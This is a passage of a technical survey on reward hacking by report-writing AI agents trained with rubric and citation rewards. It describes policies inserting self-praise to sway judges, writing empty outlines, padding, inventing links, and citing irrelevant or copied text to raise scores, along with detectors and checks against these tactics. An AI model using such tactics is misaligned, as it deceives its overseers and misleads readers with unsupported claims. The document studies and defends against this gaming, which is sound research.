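The researchers had the same judge regrade these answers under stricter rules. The judge could no longer give credit for claims of correctness alone, and it had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The researchers then removed credit where the quotation was missing or only contained a heading or a request for an answer. The average score over 4,096 answers, including those that did not need regrading, fell from 0.830 to 0.422 after the regrading, and to 0.404 after the quotation check.

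Most of the correction therefore came from the new instructions, not the check. But the judge regraded under both a requirement to quote and an instruction to ignore claims, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The original scores had also become a weak training signal. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a question received full credit, so the rubric score could not reward an honest answer more than an empty one. A stricter judge could restore the differences in score. But Wang, Shi and colleagues used the stricter grading only to measure the problem, not as a training reward, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to game it.

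In another run, the larger model's instructions no longer told it to maximize its score, and the policy instead learned to write outlines that told the reader what to explain without explaining it. A simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers after 896 steps, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search for self-praise would have missed most of these outlines, so the screening rules catch only gaming that somebody has noticed. Requiring a quotation for every criterion is more general, because a quotation should be hard to find when an answer leaves out the required content.

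Padding usually contains something a judge can quote. For example, a stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor is good evidence that the report contains a disclaimer. Quotations also help little with criteria that require something to be absent, such as repetition, because a judge can't quote text that isn't there. To compare finished models, the researchers used a second, stricter judge and told it to watch for mechanical repetition but not to penalize verbose organization.

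Changing the first stage of training worked better against self-praise than any of this. In the paper's proposed method, the policy writes its own answers and learns from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities, instead of imitating complete answers. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its answers contained the suspicious language, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that imitation had taught the other policy to claim compliance, and that the judge then rewarded those claims.

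### Adding criteria against known tricks

Developers can write a criterion against a trick they have seen. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a model trained to follow instructions that began adding claims that its response was perfect and met every requirement. The researchers added two criteria to every training example so that the judge would check for such attempts to influence it. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments. They also trained the judge, which helped reduce the gaming.

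These criteria had an unusually strong effect because an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single line of self-praise could therefore reduce the reward to 0. In a weighted sum, the same line would lose only the share of the score assigned to that criterion, and the policy could make up the loss on other criteria.

An all-or-nothing reward would rarely work for long reports. The leading commercial agents in *ResearchRubrics* met less than 68% of the criteria on average. If a report had a 68% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it would meet all of them about once in 2,200 attempts. Nearly every group of reports would receive only zero rewards, leaving GRPO with no signal to train on. A developer could instead cancel the reward only when a report fails an anti-gaming criterion.

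Such criteria target gaming that somebody has already noticed. A criterion against self-praise, for example, would not penalize an invented reference or a page of irrelevant background.

### Learning to write rubrics from human preferences

Experts may be able to tell which of two reports is better even if they can't list all the reasons in advance. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' choices between reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Its dataset has over 5,000 research questions with two reports each. At least three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

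The rubric writer trains with GRPO too. It proposes several rubrics for a question, and each earns a reward with three parts:

- +1 if a judge using the rubric scores the experts' preferred report higher, and −1 if it does not;
- a score from a language model for the rubric's coherence, coverage and relevance;
- −1 if the rubric is not in the required format.

Once trained, the model writes a rubric for each new question, and a judge uses it to score reports while a report-writing agent is being trained. The researchers report substantial gains on DeepResearch Bench, both for a single agent and for a system that divides the work between several roles. This evidence comes directly from report-writing agents, but language models graded the reports for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. These four criteria don't test whether the citations support the claims.

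The rubric writer can learn to detect a fault that nobody has described, but only if that fault affected the experts' choices. Before the experts saw the reports, Lv and colleagues removed those with obvious factual errors, disorganized or inconsistent citations, or superficial collections of facts. The remaining pairs were closer in quality, so the rubric writer could learn finer distinctions from them. However, the filtering also removed many of the examples from which it could have learned to penalize citation gaming.

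The first part of the reward checks only whether the rubric ranks the pair correctly. If experts tended to prefer the longer report, a rubric that favoured length would often earn +1, whatever the experts' reasons were. The preferences also come from reports written before the agent's training, so they can't reflect tricks the agent learns later unless those tricks resemble faults in the original reports.

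### Finding gaming in training logs

A developer can look for signs of gaming and then intervene, instead of trying to prevent every trick. To test such detection, researchers need training runs in which they know when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who planted flaws in a reward to see how quickly a policy would find them, built a test environment called CHERRL for this purpose.

CHERRL uses two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric, and the other decides whether it earns the bonus for the planted feature. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. They date the start of gaming to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature pass set thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most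 common result.

Rewarding self-praise can greatly reduce a model's performance. The original Qwen3-4B model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The team also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with analysis tools that reads the training log, including the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores. The researchers do not show it the bonus or tell it which feature they planted. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, measures how often the suspected trick appears, and narrows down the step at which the trick began.

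These are the results of its best version on the six runs in which gaming appeared:

| Planted feature | Training task | Gaming began (step) | Range across thresholds | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
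| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of the total error came from the format run, where gaming spread slowly, probably because the format was hard for the small policy to produce. In most of the other runs, the planted feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of the start of gaming, so a developer would have little time to react. General-purpose coding agents also detected gaming in all six runs but estimated its start less accurately, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed it in three runs.

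RHDA can find gaming that nobody has described in advance. Because RHDA compares reports from different stages of training, it can also, in principle, detect a fault that every current report shares. DR Tulu's evolving rubric can't use such a fault. RHDA doesn't repair anything, so a developer would still have to return to an earlier version of the agent and change the rubric or the judge. All six runs in this comparison contained gaming, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm.

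Padding would probably be harder to detect than these planted features. Self-praise and blessing phrases look out of place in an answer, but a report can grow longer because the agent found more evidence. The detector would have to judge whether the added text was useful, which the training judge got wrong.

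## Checking that cited sources exist

An existence check tests only for the first of the four citation failures, a source that doesn't exist. The simplest version looks up the source and doesn't need a language model.

### From a link to a verdict

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links in three steps:

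1. Extract every web address from the text.
2. Ask the server for each page's status without downloading the page, and make a full request if the server refuses the short one. An error code or a failed connection usually means that the link doesn't resolve.
3. Look up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the link is stale, meaning that the page once existed. If it has none, the researchers count the link as invented.

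The third step matters because the remedy for stale links is a fresher search index, while the remedy for invented links is to require each citation to match a source the agent retrieved.

Many references to papers and court cases have no link, so a checker has to compare the title, authors, year and venue with a database such as Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. This comparison can also catch an identifier that belongs to another paper, which a link check can miss because the link opens normally. Rao and colleagues cite Ansari's analysis of 100 fabricated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. About two thirds were entirely invented, 27% got some details of a real reference wrong, and 4% misused a real identifier. Rao and colleagues expect a link check to catch all three kinds, but it can miss the misused identifiers.

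The comparison has to tolerate small mistakes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, accepts a misspelled author name or a wrong year as long as the other details still identify one real work. A real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, and so does an identifier that leads to a different work.

### How often links are invented

Rao and colleagues ran the link check on answers to the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. They analysed about 23,000 links from two report-writing agents and eight chat models with search.

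| System | Links | Not resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Two Gemini models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |

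Across the ten systems, 3% to 13% of links were invented and 5% to 18% didn't resolve. When the links are pooled, the two agents invented 10.7% of their links and the eight chat models 4.8%. Rao and colleagues conclude that report-writing agents have the highest invention rates, but Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower invention rate than six of the chat models. One agent's poor result is weak evidence about agents in general. All ten systems date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

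Gemini's agent also included more links per report, which widens the gap in how many invented links a reader encounters. It averaged 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two were invented.

A longer reference list did not mean fewer errors per reference. On ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, GPT-5.1 produced 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% did not resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 28.3 links per question, and 9.4% failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 10.7, and 4.2% failed. Three models are too few to show that citing more causes more errors. The researchers also took these links from the records of each provider's search tool, which can include pages that the model retrieved but didn't cite, so the failure rates may reflect the search index as much as the model.

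They also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude, the rate reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned the procedure into urlhealth, an 83-line open-source tool that a model can call while it writes. The tool labels each link as live, dead (missing but archived), likely hallucinated (missing and never archived) or unknown. The team gave it to three chat models with search and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions, checking and correcting their links over several rounds.

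| Model | Not resolving, without tool | Not resolving, with tool | Reported reduction | Unknown, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the claim that failures fell below 1% is less certain. A separate breakdown in the paper classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely hallucinated and 0.6% as dead, a total of 2.4%. That breakdown covers every link the model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped.

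Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to open 600 unknown links from the answers written without the tool, and 11% were dead. If 11% of GPT-5.1's unknown links were also dead, its failure rate would rise by about two percentage points.

The tool also depends on a model that can act on the results. In an early test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links were still not live, and 48 invented links remained.

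### Citing only retrieved pages

A developer can instead prevent the agent from inventing links by using a citation store, in which a program saves each page the agent retrieves and gives it a number. The agent cites a page by writing its number, and the program inserts the address, so the agent never writes one itself. The program rejects any number that isn't in the store.

Rao and colleagues suspect that agents invent links by blending parts of addresses they have seen. They suggest that OpenAI's agent may have done better because it restricts links to pages it visited, though they couldn't inspect its design.

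The system in *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which writes grant proposals, first collects at least 60 papers and stores notes on them. The parts that draft the literature survey may then cite only papers in those notes.

Restricting citations to a store of pages the search tool returned guarantees only that the tool returned the source. The page may have disappeared since then, and an irrelevant page in the store is as easy to cite as a relevant one. When the agent writes a claim from memory, it has to search for a source, leave the claim uncited, or attach the closest page in the store. If the reward favours citations, attaching the closest page is the easiest way to earn it.

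### Whether invention is gaming or error

A model may invent a reference because it can't recall the real one. It may also have learned to do so from a grader that counts references without opening them and so gives invented ones full credit. Naboulsi tried to separate these explanations in a pre-registered study, whose hypotheses and planned analyses were made public before any model answered a question. The study used open models that wrote single answers from memory, without search.

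The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known sources, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Naboulsi compared 12 model versions from three families at four stages of training: the base model, which has learned only to predict text, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on preferences, and the final release.

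Each version answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question, one asked for at least two academic citations, one allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

Naboulsi reports both a registered analysis and a corrected one because the registered procedure had a flaw. In that procedure, a program looked for each citation in several databases, and a language model with web search re-examined only those the databases had not confirmed. A hand check then found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the databases were fabricated. Before running the main statistical tests, Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and it classified 27% of them as fabricated. Only the corrected analysis includes these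 changes.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Corrected | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Base models: question only → citations requested | 9.0% → 0.8% | 8.7% → 0.7% |
| Later stages: question only → citations requested | 34.2% → 73.7% | 31.7% → 57.2% |
| Gap between those two changes | 47.8 points | 33.5 points |
| Later stages: citations requested minus long answer requested | 28.4 points | 12.6 points |
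| Obscure real sources: base model → final release | 4.8% → 56.7% | 4.5% → 49.8% |

The two analyses agree on the direction of every result but not on its size. The sizes differ most where the prompt asked for citations, because those answers contained more citations that the databases could wrongly confirm. The exact percentages are still uncertain after the correction, because a hand check found that about one in five of the language model's "fabricated" verdicts was wrong.

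Asking for citations raised fabrication in the later stages far more than asking for a long answer did, so length doesn't explain the effect. Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, since each additional citation is another chance for fabrication. Naboulsi later added three models and adjusted for citation count. The odds ratio between base and later models (where 1 means no gap) fell from 6.75 to 2.28 in the corrected analysis and from 3.98 to 1.48 in the registered one.

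The low fabrication rates for base models don't show that they cite accurately, because in the original 12, only 5% to 21% of base models' answers contained any citation. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added base models, behaved like the later stages, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations.

Two analyses count against the idea that a reward taught the models to fabricate. Naboulsi had predicted that training would increase fabrication most sharply on questions about obscure real sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but neither analysis supported this. The analysis of the original 12 models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The analysis of 15 models had an 83% chance, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

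The timing also fits poorly with that explanation. Most of the rise had already happened after fine-tuning on example answers, before the models trained on preferences, and the later stages added much less.

Another experiment shows that a grader that scores only surface features would reward the behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple model to compare answers by their number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The grader was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than how plausible their details looked.

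Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Models that follow instructions well may simply supply citations when asked, whether or not they know any. Settling the matter would require training models with different rewards. How the first invented references arise may matter less to a developer than whether the reward counts them, because a reward that counts them will reinforce them.

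### False alarms and blind spots

Many working pages return an error to an automated visitor. In the ExpertQA answers, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links returned code 403 (access refused), and most of these pointed to academic publishers. A checker that treated every error as a missing page would penalize an agent for citing journals. Reddit also limits automated requests, and counting all Reddit links as failures would raise GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

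Rao and colleagues therefore did not count code 403 as a failure. When they opened a sample of 383 such links in a browser, they classified 99.7% as not dead. But only 15.9% displayed the page. Another 83.8% led to a paywall or other barrier, which shows that the site is working but not that the page exists. If a site blocks every automated visitor, an invented address there looks the same as a real one. An agent that is not penalized for links whose status is unknown could learn to cite such sites.

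The archive also introduces errors, because a real page that moved before the Wayback Machine saved a copy counts as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their invention rates as lower bounds because they excluded many uncertain links, but gaps in the archive inflate those rates.

In Naboulsi's study, database searches alone gave the correct verdict for only 46% of 50 hand-checked citations, while calling every citation real would have scored 88%. Academic indexes don't cover US case law, for example, so a case missing from them may still exist. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement with the hand check to 96%. On a harder set of 150 citations, the full procedure was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

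The language model also became stricter partway through the almost 32,000 citations. Its share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, though the mix of citations barely changed. Under GRPO, such a shift would mostly cancel out if it affected all reports equally, but if it mainly affected hard-to-find sources, it would teach the agent to avoid them.

### Checking only a sample

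Requesting a page is cheap enough to do for every link. Searching the web to confirm each reference costs more, so a developer may check only a few. Suppose a report has 40 references, 4 of them invented, and a grader checks 5 at random. The chance of missing all four is

(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × (34 ÷ 38) × (33 ÷ 37) × (32 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.57

| References checked | Chance of missing all four |
|---|---|
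| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 37 or more | 0% |

If the grader checks five references, a report with four invented ones gets the same perfect score as a clean report more than half the time. Training would still favour clean reports on average, since they never lose points, but the signal would be noisy. The sample also has to be random, because if the grader always checked the first five references, the agent could learn to put the ones most likely to be real first.

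### Repair and disguise

Even if the checker tests every link perfectly, the agent can still raise its score in several ways. Suppose the score is the share of links that work, and 4 of a report's 40 links fail.

| What the agent does | Working links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Deletes the four failed links | 36 of 36 | 1.00 |
| Replaces them with live but irrelevant pages | 40 of 40 | 1.00 |
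| Replaces them with sources that back the claims | 40 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Keeps them and adds 40 live links | 76 of 80 | 0.95 |

Only the fourth option, finding the right source, gives the reader evidence for all the claims. If the agent deletes the links, the reader can at least notice that the claims have no source, whereas citing irrelevant pages hides this. The check gives all three the same score, so if finding the right source takes more searches, and each search lowers the agent's reward, training will favour deleting the links or citing irrelevant pages.

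A reward for the number of citations would further favor replacing the links over deleting them, because replacing them keeps all 40 citations while deleting them leaves 36. The results for urlhealth are ambiguous in the same way, because Rao and colleagues measured whether the final links worked but not whether the new ones supported the text.

Properly repairing a citation requires finding the right source, which is harder. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. They took passages from computer-science papers and removed one citation from each. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching Semantic Scholar or inspecting a result, and had to choose a paper it had retrieved. Like a citation store, this restriction prevents the model from inventing a reference. The GRPO reward was 1 if the model chose the paper originally cited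 and 0 otherwise.

On 299 test passages, training raised the success rate from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Searching for the passage's first eight content words and taking the top result succeeded 35.5% of the time. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

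The test was easier than repairing a real report, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper a simple search could find. It was stricter in one respect, because only the original citation counted as correct, even though another paper may support the same sentence equally well. The trained model still failed to recover the original citation in about 40% of cases. Whenever it chose a different paper, that paper was real, so the citation would pass an existence check.

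## Checking claim by claim that sources support the text

Unlike an existence check, a support check compares each claim with the text of the source it cites. It usually works in five steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Match each claim with the sources it cites.
3. Get the text of those sources. Some systems store what the agent's search tool returned, while others download the page again.
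4. Have a judge rate how well the text supports the claim.
5. Combine the ratings into one score for the report.

The other steps in checking claims can change the score as much as the judge's rating, which gets most of the attention. A report-writing agent can learn to exploit any of these steps.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao and colleagues gave DR Tulu a citation reward in addition to its rubric score. The judge gives each claim two marks:

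- **Recall** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge decides that it doesn't need one, and 0 if it does.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The two marks combine into a claim score, known as F1:

claim score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

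The reward for the whole report is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

A citation resolves if its ID matches a piece of text that the agent's tools returned, so the last term penalizes invented citations.

Suppose a report makes ten claims, and all of its citations resolve:

| Claims | Recall | Precision | Score per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
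| 6 fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 without a citation they need | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average claim score is 7.33 ÷ 10 = 0.733, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.733 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.84.

When the judge is consistent, the support rating alone determines the score of every cited claim, so the precision mark hardly affects the result. Text that supports a claim even partly is also relevant to it, so precision is 1. Text that doesn't support the claim gives a recall of 0, so the claim scores 0 whether or not the text is relevant.

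Precision doesn't discourage surplus citations either. The judge receives all the text cited for a claim as a single passage, so a claim with one good source and four irrelevant ones can still get a full score.

The share of citations that resolve is also easy to raise. A report with ten unsupported claims and no citations gets a reward of 0. If the agent cites one irrelevant search result for one of those claims, every citation resolves, and the reward rises to 0.4.

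### Raising the reward without repairing a claim

Because the reward averages over claims, an agent can raise it by adding claims that are certain to pass. The table shows how several changes would affect the same ten-claim report.

| Change | Average claim score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.84 |
| Find sources that fully support the two uncited claims | 0.933 | 0.96 |
| Delete the two uncited claims | 0.917 | 0.95 |
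| Add ten cited sentences copied from sources | 0.867 | 0.92 |
| Add ten sentences that need no citation | 0.867 | 0.92 |
| Split each fully supported claim into two | 0.833 | 0.90 |

Adding the copied sentences doubles the report's length but fixes none of the four faulty claims. With 30 copied sentences, the reward reaches 0.96, the same as for finding the missing sources. With more than 30, copying earns a higher reward than finding the sources.

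DR Tulu's evolving rubric could add a criterion against copying, but Shao and colleagues don't report how well that works. The criterion would lower the report's score by a fixed amount, while each additional copied sentence would still raise the citation reward a little.

An agent can game the score equally well with sentences that need no citation. An introduction, a transition or a summary of earlier findings can get a recall of 1 because the judge exempts it, and its precision is automatically 1. A sentence in the conclusion that repeats earlier findings can therefore score the same as a perfectly supported claim.

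A report in Shao and colleagues' paper shows how this might look in practice. The report is meant to explain how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. It cites the same source five times for nearly the same point, that the disorders linked to this gene follow dominant inheritance. Its explanation, that the variant most likely has a toxic gain-of-function effect, is outside the citation tags. The tags that follow contain safer statements, such as that a public database classifies the variant as pathogenic.

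A single report can't show that the citation reward caused this, since the model may have learned to do it from the example reports it imitated before reinforcement learning. But the reward would do little to discourage it.

### DeepRubric's version of the reward

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, describe another report-writing agent, whose citation reward they adapted from DR Tulu's. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replaced the share of citations that resolve with a broader format score:

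format score = valid share × meaningful share × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

- The valid share is the proportion of citation IDs that match retrieved text.
- The meaningful share is the proportion of cited passages with at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters.
- Spread is higher when the citations are distributed evenly through the report.
- Count is the number of different valid citations divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

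These additions close some gaps. A report consisting of one well-supported sentence earns the maximum score of 1 under DR Tulu's formula but about 0.9 under DeepRubric's, because it has only one citation. DeepRubric's count also stops rewarding additional citations after six, although a long report can easily reach that number.

The filter for meaningful passages stops the agent from citing a symbol or a single word, but not from citing something trivial. "Vitamin D is a vitamin" passes because it has five words and 22 characters. The spread term could encourage unnecessary citations, because a report with most of its evidence in one section would score slightly higher if the agent also cited sources for its general background.

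DeepRubric also lets the agent decide where a cited claim begins and ends, because each pair of citation tags defines one claim. The agent could therefore split a well-supported sentence into several short claims, as in the last row of the table above, without adding information.

The judge's instructions may favour copying as well. They define full support as most of the statement coming from the source, and add that the two should be "almost identical". A copied sentence fits that definition better than one that compares three trials, which won't closely match any of them. The instructions also count a claim as partly supported when more than half of it matches the source, even if a small part contradicts the source. That small part could be a trial's result, and the claim would still score 0.67.

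### Training with and without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues tested how much the citation reward contributed to DR Tulu's training. They trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without, and kept everything else the same.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
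| ScholarQA | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The copy without the citation reward did slightly better on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward accounts for most of the improvement at this stage.

But only the ScholarQA score includes citation quality, and citation precision and recall make up half of it. That score barely changed, though better content could have hidden a small decline in citations. Both copies had also trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the reward from the start.

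The main training run suggests that the citation reward matters over longer training. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because the reward had stopped improving and the judge calls slowed training dramatically. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The model had apparently learned to cite well by step 650 and kept doing so for a while without the reward. A comparison that lasted only 650 steps could easily have missed the later decline.

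During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. OpenAI's agent scored 77.4 on precision and 43.1 on recall, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the grader had to extract the text from the whole pages that OpenAI's agent linked to.

Better scores on this benchmark don't rule out gaming either. The benchmark and the reward both use a language model to rate how well the cited text supports each claim, so copied or trivial sentences could raise both.

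### Claims without their own citation

Writers don't usually repeat a citation after every sentence, so a support check needs a rule for claims without one. In *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 62.5% of the claims they could check against a source had their own citation. The rest relied on a citation elsewhere in the report.

In one example, a sentence cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency. The next sentence attributes the increase in efficiency to layers of different semiconductor materials but has no citation. A reader would assume that the same source supports both sentences.

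Han and colleagues handle this with back-tracking. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, and the program adds their citations to the claim's own:

sources to check = the claim's citations + citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

They estimate that this lets the check reach about 91% of verifiable claims. In a test on 131 claims without their own citation, 71% of the citations that back-tracking recovered were correct. A simpler method, which collected every citation within a certain distance, found up to 93% of the right citations but also many irrelevant ones. A wrongly recovered citation can make a well-supported claim fail, but it can't make a claim pass by itself, because the judge still has to find support in the text.

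Other benchmarks handle uncited sentences differently. According to Han and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench ignores them, ResearcherBench treats them as ungrounded, and ReportBench searches the web for evidence.

Suppose a report makes ten factual claims. Six cite a source that supports them, two are supported by a source cited in an earlier sentence, and two have no source.

| Rule for uncited claims | Claims that pass |
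|---|---|
| Ignore them | 6 of 6 |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 |
| Ask the judge whether they need a citation, as DR Tulu does | 6 to 8 of 10 |
| Recover earlier citations, as DEER does | 8 of 8 |

The same report can score anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how the check treats uncited claims. If the check ignores them, an agent can improve its score by removing the citation from any claim that might fail. If it counts them as failures, the agent has a reason to attach a citation to every sentence, including conclusions it reached itself.

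DEER's perfect ratio excludes the two claims with no source. They lower a separate measure, evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that the program can trace to a source. A developer who trained an agent on only the ratio would reward unsourced claims, or at least not discourage them.

### Few safe claims or many risky ones

So far, precision and recall have referred to citations, but they can also apply to the facts in a report. Factual precision is the share of the report's claims that have support, and factual recall is the share of the facts a good report should contain that the report includes.

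Suppose a good report on vitamin D and fractures should contain 20 facts. Every supported claim in these three invented reports is one of those facts.

| Report | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Factual recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Balanced | 16 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sprawling | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Rewarding only precision favours the cautious report, because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong, while the sprawling report does better if only recall is rewarded, since its 12 unsupported claims don't lower its score.

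DR Tulu's claim score is also called F1, but it doesn't balance these two risks. Both of its marks apply only to claims already in the report, so leaving out a fact never lowers the score. DR Tulu relies on its rubric to reward content.

DEER offsets its ratios with measures of quantity. It gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the numbers of supported or otherwise valid claims, supporting citations and supporting references. Under its formulas, a report reaches the top score with 136 claims, 91 citations and 37 references.

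These thresholds don't depend on the question, so a short, complete answer to a narrow question would lose points. Han and colleagues designed DEER to evaluate reports, not to train agents. If a developer used these counts as a reward, the agent could reach the thresholds by adding easy facts, and the claim count includes some statements that need no outside evidence.

Grading against a list of required facts makes trivial claims less useful, because "Vitamin D is a vitamin" would earn no credit unless the list included it. Zhu and colleagues build such lists by having a language model break a topic into smaller questions and retrieve documents for each one. The model then uses this material to write both the research question and its rubric. The judge sees the supporting evidence for each factual criterion when it grades the report.

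The quality of the list then matters most. Zhu and colleagues had a second model review every question and its rubric. It revised 91.5% of them and rejected another 7.9%, so fewer than 1% passed unchanged. Some revisions may have been minor, but a developer who skipped the review would be training on rubrics that the second model almost always revised or rejected. A rubric also gives an agent no credit for finding an important fact that the rubric's documents didn't contain.

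### When a supported claim is false

A support check can establish that a claim matches its source, but the source may be wrong. If an agent repeats an error from a blog, the claim gets full marks. The same happens if the agent cites a guideline as current medical advice when a newer edition has reversed it.

Checking claims against short passages can also miss qualifications elsewhere in the source. Suppose a search result includes a paper's finding that vitamin D reduced fractures, but the paper's next paragraph limits this finding to people who also took calcium. A judge given only the search result would rate the broader claim as fully supported.

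Rules for handling missing text can weaken a check even further. In a separate test of DR Tulu on genetics questions, when only a source's title was available, the judge had to count a claim as supported if the title suggested that the paper was probably relevant. This resembles the topical matching that Mahmoud and colleagues found among rubric judges' errors.

DEER's "claim factuality" measure has the same limitation, because it is the share of verifiable claims that the cited sources support. Han and colleagues partly address this by also rating the sources. They treat academic journals and official statistics as reliable, and personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. This would catch the blog, but probably not the outdated guideline.

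*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also looks beyond the cited sources for selected claims. The benchmark compares reports that different agents wrote for the same question. When a judgment depends on a particular claim, the judge can request verification. A program then checks the links cited in the report and runs a limited search for other evidence. That search could find the newer guideline, which a check of the cited source alone would miss.

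The judge in CompareDR uses the verification findings when it grades or compares reports. Verification doesn't produce a separate score, so an agent couldn't raise an average by adding trivial claims that pass. However, the judge has to recognize which claims are worth checking, and a false claim that looks unimportant or plausible may never reach the verifier.

CompareDR's evaluator agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.746. These figures concern which report people preferred overall, so they don't show how often the verification of individual claims was correct.

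### How reliable the judges are

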